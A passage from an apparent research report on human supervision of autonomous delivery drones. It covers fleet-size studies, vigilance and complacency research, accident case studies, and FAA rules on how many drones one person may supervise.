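| Adams and colleagues | Six delivery pilots | Watched the airspace and paused launches | Crewed aircraft and bad weather | Almost none, from about 30 to 76 |
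| ASSURE | Nobody, since it was a computer model | Watched up to 100 delivery drones and sometimes handled a problem | Lost links, collisions and airspace emergencies, one at a time | Small |
| Oregon State University | Certified pilots | Commanded four aircraft and answered the radio | Other aircraft | Not tested |
| Aerospace America, on NASA's still pictures | Operators | Commented on the screen | None | Operators expected trouble with 10 |
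| Xu and colleagues | Six drone pilots | Rerouted inspection drones and sometimes flew them by hand | Failed satellite navigation | Less awareness of the drones' condition, mostly from 5 to 10 |

Larger fleets cause the most trouble when the operator has to follow or command individual aircraft. Xu and colleagues asked pilots about the condition of particular drones, while Adams and colleagues asked mainly about crewed aircraft and the system as a whole. Monk's Reaper pilots had to respond to conflicts for each aircraft but slowed only slightly when they had more aircraft, so their results fall in between.

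The two sides also compare different fleet sizes. NASA's researchers expected the job to change between four and 10 aircraft, and awareness in FleetScape fell most between five and 10. The Wing study started at 27 drones, by which point the pilots had probably stopped following each one. Both sides could be right, because fleet size may matter a great deal until the operator stops following individual drones, and much less after that. None of these studies tested the same people on the same job across the whole range of fleet sizes.

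The two sides also disagree about what counts as good performance. Adams and colleagues judged it by workload, attention and awareness, while people who want to limit the number of drones per operator worry mostly about an operator who responds too late or not at all. The Wing pilots' response to the weather shows that operators can do well on Adams and colleagues' measures and still react slowly.

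Those who think the number of drones per supervisor hardly matters have a strong argument about cost and boredom. If drones almost never need help, a strict limit would mostly mean paying more people to watch screens on which nothing happens. Limited early field data from humanitarian drone logistics, published in December 2025, also suggest a link between greater autonomy and system performance.

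But much of this research assumes "reliable autonomy" without testing it. The Wing pilots' simulated drones had no deliberately introduced faults, and ASSURE assumed that drones would respond properly to most unexpected events. If a software fault or a storm proves that assumption wrong, more drones in a larger fleet will need the same operator at once. The case for large fleets therefore depends more on evidence about how drones fail than on operators' perceived workload.

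A better experiment would give the same pilots fleets of 5, 10, 30 and 100 drones in random order. It would include faults in single drones and encounters with crewed aircraft that require a command, and would measure how long the pilots took to give the right command. It would also have to be much longer. Suppose pilots miss 10% of problems with a small fleet and 20% with a large one. Researchers would need about 200 problems per fleet size for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if the problems were independent. At four problems an hour, that would take 50 hours of supervision for each fleet size, compared with six in the Wing study.

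## How supervision of reliable automation fails

As delivery drones become more reliable, their operators get less practice at helping them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants. Designers automate the work they understand and leave people the rest, which is usually harder. The operator must monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

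Bainbridge saw difficulties with both taking over from automation and monitoring it. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and the operator needs them most when something unusual has gone wrong. Monitoring requires steady attention to a screen on which little happens. If an alarm does the monitoring instead, someone still has to notice when the alarm stops working. A company also installs a computer because the computer makes certain decisions better than a person, but then asks a person to check those decisions. An operator can't verify how the software separated hundreds of flight paths, and can at best judge whether the result looks acceptable.

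Bainbridge based this argument on other people's studies and on examples from industry. Later researchers have tested its parts separately and found stronger evidence for some than for others.

### Attention during a long watch

Vigilance is the ability to stay ready for a rare signal. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and respond to occasional jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour.

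Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, claims that nobody can watch such a display effectively for more than about half an hour. That is a little too strong, since Mackworth's observers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps, but an operator who missed a quarter of approaching helicopters would be a poor safeguard.

Supervising drones is more varied than watching a dial. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, tested whether attention still declines when people have several things to do. 131 psychology students supervised four simulated military drones for two hours, handling about two small tasks a minute. The hardest task was checking whether software had correctly marked enemy tanks in a photograph.

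When the software was right only 60% of the time, the students' accuracy on this task was fairly stable for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. They could see on the map that the mission was nearly over, which probably encouraged a final effort. The decline was smaller when the software was right 87% of the time. Accuracy also declined less on an easier task, counting shapes.

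In standard laboratory tests, most of the decline comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes, so variety may delay it. But the students' engagement, a measure of energy, motivation and alertness, still fell by 1.3 standard deviations, a very large drop, so giving a delivery operator small chores is unlikely to be enough. The kind of task may matter more. Wohleber describes an earlier experiment by Parsons and colleagues in which the decline disappeared when people who detected a threat could also act against it. Delivery operators might benefit in a similar way from deciding when to pause launches for weather, instead of acknowledging that the software has done so.

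The evidence for shorter watches is stronger. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their performance. Given this and Wohleber's results, changing tasks every 30 to 45 minutes is a sensible starting point for a quiet shift.

The drawback is that each new operator starts without knowing what is happening. Bainbridge notes that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking control. Short flights make the handover easier in drone delivery. The incoming operator could take each new launch while the outgoing operator finished the flights already in the air, so handing over the whole fleet would take about ten minutes.

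### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Long, quiet shifts also make people bored. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles mostly organised themselves and needed the operator's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time, and one slept for nearly half an hour. They also became less able to keep their attention on the task as the session went on.

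Some distracted participants still performed well. The best performer paid attention for most of the session, but the second-best scored only 1% worse despite being distracted for almost a third of it. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third. Cummings and colleagues concluded that people can manage boredom by switching their attention back to the task often enough.

The second-best performer spent about two hours in a political argument, looking back at the screen roughly 42 times an hour, or once every 86 seconds on average. That would be often enough to notice an approaching storm, but usually not to avoid the helicopter in the earlier example. With 40 seconds until the aircraft meet, a 12-second descent, a two-second link delay and a quick seven-second response, the operator would have to look within 19 seconds. Without an alarm, someone who looked every 86 seconds would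 do so only about 22% of the time.

The experiment scored how quickly people found and destroyed targets, so it didn't test this kind of emergency. Performance also varied widely between people. The best target-finding scores were higher, and the worst lower, than those in a busier experiment on the same simulator. A company that looked only at average performance could easily miss an operator who had fallen asleep.

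One countermeasure is an engagement check, which prompts the operator to pay attention. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, tested this with nine students who each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions. In one session, chimes sounded in their headphones at a rate that rose and fell. The chimes brought no overall benefit, and scores were slightly lower with them, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some participants were confused about why they were being prompted when they were already attentive.

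These students were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with about 44% in the earlier experiment, so the chimes had little distraction to reduce. The students scored as unusually resistant to boredom on a questionnaire and were competing for a prize. The chimes may have helped the most distracted participant, who scored above the group's average with them and below it without them. But that person's own score was lower in the session with chimes, so this is weak evidence.

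Checks that require some action aren't necessarily better. Bainbridge points out that people who must keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they mean. Pressing a button every ten minutes would show that an operator was awake, but not that they knew about the helicopter.

Hobbs suggests in Marchbank's article that remote pilot stations might be better without comfortable chairs and subdued lighting, which encourage sleepiness. Hobbs also proposes a ban on unnecessary interruptions during critical phases of flight and crew changes, like the one airlines have below 10,000 feet. Because delivery drones take off all day, the ban would make most sense for them during handovers and emergencies.

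### Trusting software that has always worked

An alert operator may still not check the automation, which researchers call complacency. The best-known experiment on it is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Participants did two tasks by hand while software monitored a set of engine gauges for faults. They caught about 33% of the faults the software missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of them.

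This suggests that complacency comes partly from having other things to do. People look less often at whatever seems least likely to need their attention, which is usually reasonable. A delivery operator whose drones have avoided every helicopter for a year will probably watch the weather and late orders rather than nearby aircraft. If the avoidance software then fails, the operator may be looking elsewhere.

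It would not be sensible for a company to make its drones less reliable, even though this would keep operators alert. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. They might then do the work themselves while still having to check the computer.

Automation bias is a related failure in which the operator accepts wrong advice from the software. It differs from complacency because the software gives the operator something specific to approve. For example, the software might recommend bringing 20 drones back to a launch site when it has no data showing that a delivery van is blocking the landing pads. The operator approves the command because the last 500 recommendations were good.

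Wohleber's students could accept or change each of the software's recommendations. At first, they agreed with the software more often than its accuracy justified, but by the end of two hours they agreed too rarely. This was unexpected, because tired people might rely on the software more to save effort. Wohleber suggests that checking the advice had become another task, and that tired participants ignored the advice to reduce their work.

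Even the more reliable version of the software in that experiment made many mistakes. Delivery software should be right far more often, so the greater danger is probably that operators will accept a rare error. Experience alone doesn't prevent this, since the drone experts accepted a report of a person who wasn't there.

Giving operators practice with wrong advice may help. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who had experienced automation failures in training checked later advice more thoroughly, though not always completely. A delivery company could include some plausible but wrong recommendations in its simulator sessions. It should also keep the evidence easy to check, as Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend for drones' explanations.

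### What drivers of partly automated cars add

Drivers of partly automated cars face a similar problem, because they must watch the road and be ready to take over while the car steers and brakes. *What Do We Tell the Drivers* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) draws lessons for these drivers from decades of experience in airline cockpits. Automation sometimes made it harder for pilots to pay attention and manage distractions, and often introduced distractions itself. Pilots also needed to know more about how the automation worked than its designers and trainers had expected.

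In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined research on drivers because earlier findings were mixed. Some studies had found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of workload, while others had found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some had also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often, as the safety driver did before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

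A driver can feel about as busy as before while looking at a phone, so drone companies can't tell from a normal workload score whether an operator is supervising. Drone operators may also have less reason to stay alert than drivers, since they aren't inside the vehicle and can't feel it move.

### Losing track of the situation

Operators who leave decisions to software can lose track of what is happening, even while looking at the screen. Researchers call this being "out of the loop", which here refers to what the operator knows rather than how the system is designed.

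Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make driving-route decisions with different amounts of help from a computer, which then stopped working. After it failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked without help. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the unaided group, but understood less of what those facts meant.

A delivery drone operator might see that 12 drones are returning but not know whether the cause is wind, traffic or a software fault. If a decision were then needed, the operator would first have to work out what had been happening, which could take much longer than giving the command.

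One countermeasure is to leave some decisions to the operator. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared levels of automation in a simulated military flight. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation.

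This supports asking for consent when there is time. Bainbridge concluded that failures lasting only seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system. Slower decisions, such as when to pause launches, are a better way to keep the operator involved.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

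The experiments above suggest that more automation improves routine work but makes people perform worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base the idea on their 2014 analysis of 18 experiments and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

That analysis ranked the versions of each system from least to most automated and calculated the correlation between this ranking and people's results. A correlation of 1 means the result always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

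| Result | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance in routine work | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |

The trade-off was much sharper in the six experiments comparing software that only gathered or analysed information with software that also chose or carried out actions. In those experiments, the correlations were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Delivery drones that divert by themselves clearly belong to the second category.

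These figures count only the direction of each difference, so they don't show how much worse people became. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and most of the participants were students.

Professionals may behave differently. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator, with different amounts of help from a computerised assistant. More automation didn't reduce the crews' workload or make them worse at handling a failure, and their awareness improved.

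The result fitted Jamieson and Skraaning's broader argument in *Response to Kaber* that researchers can't reliably use small laboratory tasks to predict how people will perform in a control room, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

Wickens and colleagues had five objections to the nuclear experiment:

- The assistant itself never failed. The fault was a valve in the plant that didn't close.
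- The awareness test asked which measurements were important, which a well-trained operator might know without knowing their current values.
- The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The researchers didn't measure routine performance, so they couldn't compare it with performance after a failure.

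Jamieson and Skraaning answered these points in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and still advise designers to be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

The objections about awareness and sample size are convincing. The crews also met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so the later failures can't have surprised them much. But the objection that the assistant never failed matters less for drone delivery, where the equipment will often fail while the supervisory software keeps working. A drone with a broken motor resembles the stuck valve, and good software should help the operator deal with it. The nuclear experiment is much weaker evidence about what happens when the software shows false information about the fleet.

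The trade-off is therefore well supported in simple tasks but unsettled for trained professionals. Delivery operators fall somewhere between these two cases, because they have professional training but use a simpler display than a nuclear crew and may not have colleagues watching the same screen.

### Not knowing what the software will do

Automation often has several modes, and the same command or event can have different effects in each. Mode confusion occurs when the operator expects the behaviour of one mode while the system is in another. Sarter and Woods studied this problem among airline pilots, who were sometimes surprised by what their flight computers did. Mode errors were present in 38% of the 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron listed in 2019.

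Suppose a delivery drone normally descends by itself unless the operator objects within 20 seconds, but a software update makes drones at one launch site wait for the operator's consent instead. A helicopter approaches one of these drones, and the operator's screen shows "Descend?" The operator follows the usual routine and lets the time run out, expecting the drone to descend. It does not, because the software is waiting for consent, as instructed.

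*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that many aviation events of this kind are failures to tell the crew what the automation is doing, which can happen even when the automation works as designed. For the delivery drone, "Will descend in 12 seconds unless you stop it" would be much clearer than "Avoidance mode 2". If the drone needed consent to descend, the message could be "Will not descend until you approve".

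Companies could also avoid confusion by using few modes and keeping them the same at every launch site. The evidence for these measures comes mainly from incidents and operators' complaints. MPATH users, for example, complained that they couldn't tell where a drone was going after it changed course. A more direct test would be to switch a drone's mode during a simulation and ask the operator what the drone will do next.

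### Changes that nobody sees

People usually notice a change on a screen because something moves or flashes. If they are looking elsewhere when the change happens, they miss that cue and have to remember the old value to realise that the new one is different. Psychologists use the term "change blindness" for the failure to notice a change.

Most of Wing's pilots missed the new line of weather text, which may be an example of this failure. The delay can be long, as with the four-minute waits in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

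The pilots in Monk and colleagues' study also had to track some changes without an alarm. Sounds warned them of other aircraft, but they had to time their surveillance tasks with stopwatches and remember to send each drone to its next task. When they had more drones, they still kept a safe distance from other traffic, but their missions became drastically less efficient. We would expect this if people respond to alarms and lose track of deadlines that have no alarm, though high workload could also explain it.

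Automation can make a change even harder to see by compensating for it. Bainbridge warned that a control system can hide a developing fault this way until the system can no longer correct it. If one of a drone's motors weakens, the flight computer may run the others harder to keep the aircraft level. The map shows a normal flight until those motors have no power to spare. Bainbridge proposed that the automation monitor how much it is compensating and report anything unusual.

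For ordinary changes, the screen can mark a new value until the operator acknowledges it, and list everything that has changed since the operator last looked. In NASA's wildfire simulation, pilots were far more likely to act on the draining battery when the assistant pointed it out, which supports drawing attention to changes. Designers must still choose which changes to mark, or the screen will fill with marks.

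### Skills that fade

Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who only monitors a process will gradually become an inexperienced one. Physical skills lose their timing, and knowledge becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it. The first generation of supervisors may do well because they once did the work by hand, but their successors won't have that experience.

Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even though they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising an instrument failure. Pilots who stayed mentally involved while the automation flew tended to keep these mental skills better.

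This matters for delivery, where operators rarely or never steer. The skills most at risk are working out why a drone has turned back and choosing quickly between returning, holding and landing. An operator with ten very reliable drones might get one real problem in 208 shifts, as calculated earlier. Spending ten minutes of every shift on two simulated problems would give that operator 416 practice problems for every real one.

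Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that wasn't practical, simulator training. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a system behaves, but fast reactions need a realistic one. Because operators can't rehearse faults nobody has imagined, they should practise set responses and also general methods, such as checking whether several drones' problems have the same cause.

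This training would weaken one of the financial arguments for automation. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. A larger fleet would give operators more real practice, but at unpredictable times, and they should not have to learn during a serious emergency.

### Planted test events

A company can keep operators in practice and measure their performance by inserting simulated events into ordinary shifts. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A drone operator's screen might show an imaginary helicopter approaching a drone, or a battery that appears to be draining too fast.

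Planted events let operators see problems more often without making the drones less reliable. They also avoid part of Bainbridge's objection, provided that the company tells operators about the tests and reveals each one immediately afterwards, so that they know the software hadn't really failed. The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues gives some reason to expect better monitoring, since people checked more when they had learned that the automation sometimes missed things. That evidence is indirect, so a delivery company should compare groups of operators with and without planted events before relying on the method.

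The measurements would be useful even if the planted events didn't improve attention. If 34 operators each worked five shifts a week, with one planted event per shift, the company would get 170 results a week. If the operators missed 10% of the events, the margin of error for that week's miss rate would be about 4.5 percentage points. A single operator would need 34 weeks to produce as many results.

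Some of the planted problems should come without an alert, as in tests of situation awareness. Their timing should vary so that operators can't learn a pattern.

Planted events also carry risks. An operator might dismiss a real helicopter as a test or be busy with a simulated one when a real one appears. The software should therefore intercept any command given in response to a test, so that no real drone turns back, and cancel the test as soon as a real problem arises. Operators should have a firm rule to treat every event as real until the screen identifies it as a test.

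## Accidents and what the supervisor could have done

Planted events test operators only on problems that someone at the company has thought of. Accidents reveal some that no one there anticipated. An accident is evidence against supervision only if someone had the information and the time to change the outcome, and investigation reports sometimes include enough detail to check this. In the United States, most of these reports come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that determines the causes of accidents but doesn't assign blame.

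### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. A battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt. The NTSB's accounts of the two flights appear in adamreport's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025). An Amazon ground crew scanned the area's rooftops at about 6:58 that morning and found nothing in the way. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the next scan wasn't due until about midday.

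| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:47:24 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 9:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 9:56:25 | The second drone leaves |
| 9:58:04 | It starts to fall from about 200 feet |
| 9:58:08 | Amazon loses contact with it about 160 feet east of the crane |

A remote operator probably couldn't have prevented the first collision. A traffic map shows aircraft, not cranes, and the drone's data showed no sign of trouble before the data stopped. Unless the operator had live video, the only useful warning would have come from someone on the ground during the roughly two hours the crane had been up.

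In the second collision, by contrast, there was plenty of time to pause launches, because the second drone took off 7 minutes 22 seconds after the first one's data stopped. It then flew for 99 seconds on much the same path as the first, and for most of that time a command to return could still have saved it.

The operator could have used this time only by treating the lost drone as a warning about the route. A sudden loss of data can also mean a broken radio link, which is often harmless. But a drone that hasn't reconnected or come home after several minutes has probably crashed, and the next drone shouldn't take the same route. Software could apply this rule automatically by holding launches on a route where a drone has vanished until someone finds out why, and a false alarm would only delay a few orders.

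The crane operator knew about the first collision immediately and had stopped work to assess it when the second drone struck. The NTSB's accounts don't cover whether anyone called Amazon, what the remote operator saw or did, or how many other drones that person was watching. The timeline therefore shows that there was time to prevent the second collision, but not that any particular person failed to use it.

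NTSB Reports' *Tolleson, AZ* (2025) reproduces the board's account of the second flight, a factual report that gives no probable cause. Amazon's own review found no fault in the drones or their supporting technology, according to AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*, and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. These inspections should make a first collision less likely, but they wouldn't stop a second drone from following the first into an obstruction the inspectors had missed.

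### The safety driver in Tempe

Investigators know much more about what the supervisor was doing in the crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official report. Uber was testing a self-driving Volvo with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over if necessary. At 9:58 pm, about 19 minutes after the driver had started operating the car, it hit a woman walking a bicycle across a street with working street lights.

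The first row of the table below comes from the NTSB's findings as Bus & Motorcoach News quotes them. The later times come from *Blind Spot*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The last column is a rough estimate.

| Time before impact | What the car did | What an attentive driver could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected the woman, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path | Notice her and stop |
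| 1.5 s | Planned to swerve round what the software treated as a stationary object, then identified a bicycle on a collision course | Swerve or slow down a little, if already reacting |
| 1.2 s | Was travelling at 40 mph and starting to slow gradually | Very little |
| 0.2 s | Alerted the driver | Nothing |

A driver travelling at 40 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 50 metres to stop. At that speed, the car would cover 50 metres in 2.8 seconds. A driver watching the road would therefore have had almost three seconds after the sensors detected the woman to notice her and still stop in time, if she was visible that early under the street lights.

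The driver was looking down towards a phone near the bottom of the centre console. Fortune (2019) reported that the phone was playing a video. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system while distracted by the phone. It also found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and a lack of adequate measures against complacency.

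Uber's decisions had left the driver as almost the only protection. Its developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they sometimes behaved erratically. Less than five months before the crash, the company had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Either an attentive driver or better software could probably have prevented this death.

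A delivery operator has a harder job than the driver in Tempe, who had one car to watch, a direct view of the road and a brake pedal. The operator has many drones to watch and usually can't see any of them. The crash is a good reason not to make constant attention the only safeguard in drone delivery, though one crash can't show how often people's attention lapses. The alert in Tempe came 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to be useful, so alarms also need to sound while the operator still has time to act.

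### When too many cars asked for help

Supervisors who pay full attention can still fail if too many requests reach them at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco while Waymo had hundreds of driverless robotaxis on the streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests came faster than the staff could answer them, and cars waited in streets that were already congested.

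Early in the blackout, the cars mostly kept driving on their own, according to The Voice of San Francisco's account of a later city hearing. The overload grew towards evening as they met more dark junctions and made more requests. Waymo told California's regulator in a filing that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which is about two per vehicle.

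The people who could see the blocked streets also had trouble reaching the company. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo attributed these delays to the same surge of requests, according to a summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the local transportation authority. A delivery company should give its emergency line separate staff, so that people can still get through to report a fleet-wide problem. In Tolleson, a crane operator with a number to call might have stopped the second drone.

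Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). If staffing was similar during the December power cut, the workers could not have cleared the queue quickly, however hard they worked. Each confirmation helped only one car at one junction, and the power cut kept producing new requests.

Someone responsible for the whole fleet had better options. Waymo could have told every car in the area to stop sending requests and treat the dark traffic lights as four-way stops, or it could have suspended the service early. It did eventually suspend the service, telling the cars to pull over and then returning them to their depots in waves. The company's account doesn't give the time of that decision, so we can't tell from it how much congestion an earlier suspension would have avoided.

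Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, although the requests came from a design choice. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and each one required a person to respond. After the outage, the company began giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they would proceed more decisively.

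This should shorten the queue, but a car that misjudges a dark junction is less likely to get a second opinion. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the remote workers had answered "no", which Waymo's account doesn't include. The case for acting without an answer is stronger for drones, which eventually run out of battery if they wait, than for cars, which block a street.

### Faults that an operator can't catch in flight

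In December 2024, two of Amazon's drones crashed during tests in Oregon. Their lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, registered rain as the ground, so the drones switched off their propellers more than 200 feet up, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). Ignoring air resistance, an object falls 200 feet in about 3.5 seconds. Even the fastest average response in NASA's detect-and-avoid studies took about twice that long.

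The NTSB found that a software update had made the sensors more vulnerable to rain. Testing the update in wet weather or grounding the drones when it rained could have prevented these crashes, regardless of how many drones each operator supervised.

Other faults leave supervisors enough time to act but are hard to see. On 17 March 2026 a Pyka Pelican Cargo, an uncrewed fixed-wing aircraft, crashed while landing on a test flight in West Virginia. Five people were supervising it: a pilot in command, a remote pilot, a ground-station operator and two observers outside. According to NTSB Reports' *Summit Point, WV* (2026), the team had measured the nearby trees as 46 feet tall from runway level, but the trees stood on lower ground. The planning software treated 46 feet as the height above the ground beneath the trees, so it placed the treetops too low. The team had also missed a tree about 15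 feet taller than its neighbours.

The aircraft made several passes to check its approach and terrain clearance. The pilot then chose to continue, and a wing hit a tree at about 60 feet. The NTSB gave the inaccurate obstacle height as the probable cause. It also noted that lidar or a similar sensor could have detected the tree and automatically aborted the landing.

The crew had time to call off this landing and could have taken manual control. But a screen based on the planning data would have shown a safe approach, so a sixth person watching it wouldn't have helped. The crew needed an independent check, such as a sensor on the aircraft or a second survey of the trees. This was a real example of the danger, described earlier, of a display that mixes heights measured from different levels.

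Some emergencies happen too fast to stop, even though someone could have prevented them a moment earlier. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2026) records one at Aberporth in Wales on 9 April 2026. A Tekever AR3, a drone that takes off vertically and then flies on its wings, stalled as it switched between the two. An observer tried to release its parachute by remote control, but the canopy didn't have time to open. The company that flew the drone found that the remote pilot had skipped a check that it was flying fast enough to make the switch. A quicker reaction to the stall probably wouldn't have helped, but software that prevented the switch below a safe speed would have made the check unnecessary.

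### What the records leave out

Several well-known delivery accidents can't be sorted in this way because the published accounts don't describe the supervisor's part. In September 2022 a Wing drone came down on a power line in Browns Plains, Queensland. Wing called it a "precautionary controlled landing" in a statement to DroneXL (2022), and said it had told the electricity company immediately, two hours before the power failed. *Wing delivery drone crashes into power lines in Australia* (Wessling, 2022) reported that about 2,000 homes lost power for 45 minutes. It isn't clear whether the software or a person chose to land, or whether anyone could see the power line.

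The same gap affects more recent crashes. An Amazon drone hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026 (AVweb, *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*, 2026). On 20 November another crashed onto a garage near Detroit after making a delivery (Jackson and Cooper, *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo*, 2026). It had hit a fibre-optic cable while climbing away and lost a propeller (The Machine Record, *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*). The FAA is investigating.

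A year earlier, an Amazon drone had clipped an overhead internet cable in Waco, Texas, also just after a delivery. Amazon said this triggered an automatic landing, according to Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*. The damage was minor, and the NTSB decided not to investigate, as Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reported. An investigation could have established whether thin cables appear on the operator's screen and whether anyone checks for them before a drone climbs, though it might not have prevented the Michigan crash.

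Even a completed investigation may provide little information about supervision. In February 2025 Amazon tested an emergency-landing function in Pendleton, Oregon, by putting a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone overhead. The delivery drone descended to avoid the other drone, hit the cart and landed. It then took off again unexpectedly and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the probable cause as the aircraft's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, yet its list of findings includes "Aircraft control - Pilot". The narrative describes nothing that the pilot did or could have done, so there is very little reason to class the accident as pilot error, but a count based on these categories would do so.

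The board's investigators didn't visit the site and relied largely on Amazon's description. Britain's list of minor drone accidents has a similar weakness, since the AAIB warns that it can't guarantee the accuracy of the information it receives.

The largest gap in the public record is cases where supervision worked, because when an operator turns a drone back in time, there is no wreckage and usually no public report. Robotaxi companies are no more open about interventions. Seven self-driving vehicle companies answered an inquiry by US Senator Ed Markey in early 2026, but none disclosed how often its remote workers intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

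Without that figure, accident counts can't show how much operators contribute. Suppose one company's drones would crash 100 times a year without help, and its operators prevent 95 of those crashes. Another company's drones would crash only five times a year, and its operators prevent none. Both companies record five crashes a year. The first would be reckless to give each operator more drones without strong evidence that they could cope, while the second might lose nothing by doing so.

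Companies could tell these cases apart by logging every alert, every command and what the operator's screen showed at the time. They could then replay each intervention in a simulator without the operator's command, to estimate whether the drone would have crashed, recovered by itself or never been in danger. Replays would be less reliable for faults that the simulator models poorly, such as rain on a lidar sensor. They would still give regulators some evidence of how often operators prevent accidents, which a list of crashes can't provide.

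## Rules on who may supervise how many drones

Regulators have to decide how many drones one person may supervise, even though companies publish almost nothing about how often their operators prevent accidents. In the United States, one person may generally supervise only one small drone at a time, and the FAA approves higher numbers company by company. Part 108, a rule the FAA proposed in August 2025, would replace most of these approvals and would not require supervisors to hold a pilot's certificate.

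### One drone per person, with exceptions

Part 107 of the US aviation regulations covers most commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds. Its section *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016) forbids anyone to steer more than one drone at once, or to act as remote pilot in command or visual observer for more than one at once. The rule also applies to drones that fly themselves, so an operator supervising two delivery drones at once would break it unless they had an exception.

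The FAA can waive this section for a company that shows it can fly several drones safely. But a Part 107 waiver can't allow paid delivery of other people's goods beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). That requires an air-carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules for charter and other on-demand flights. Those rules were written for aircraft with people aboard, so the company also needs exemptions from requirements such as keeping registration papers in the aircraft.

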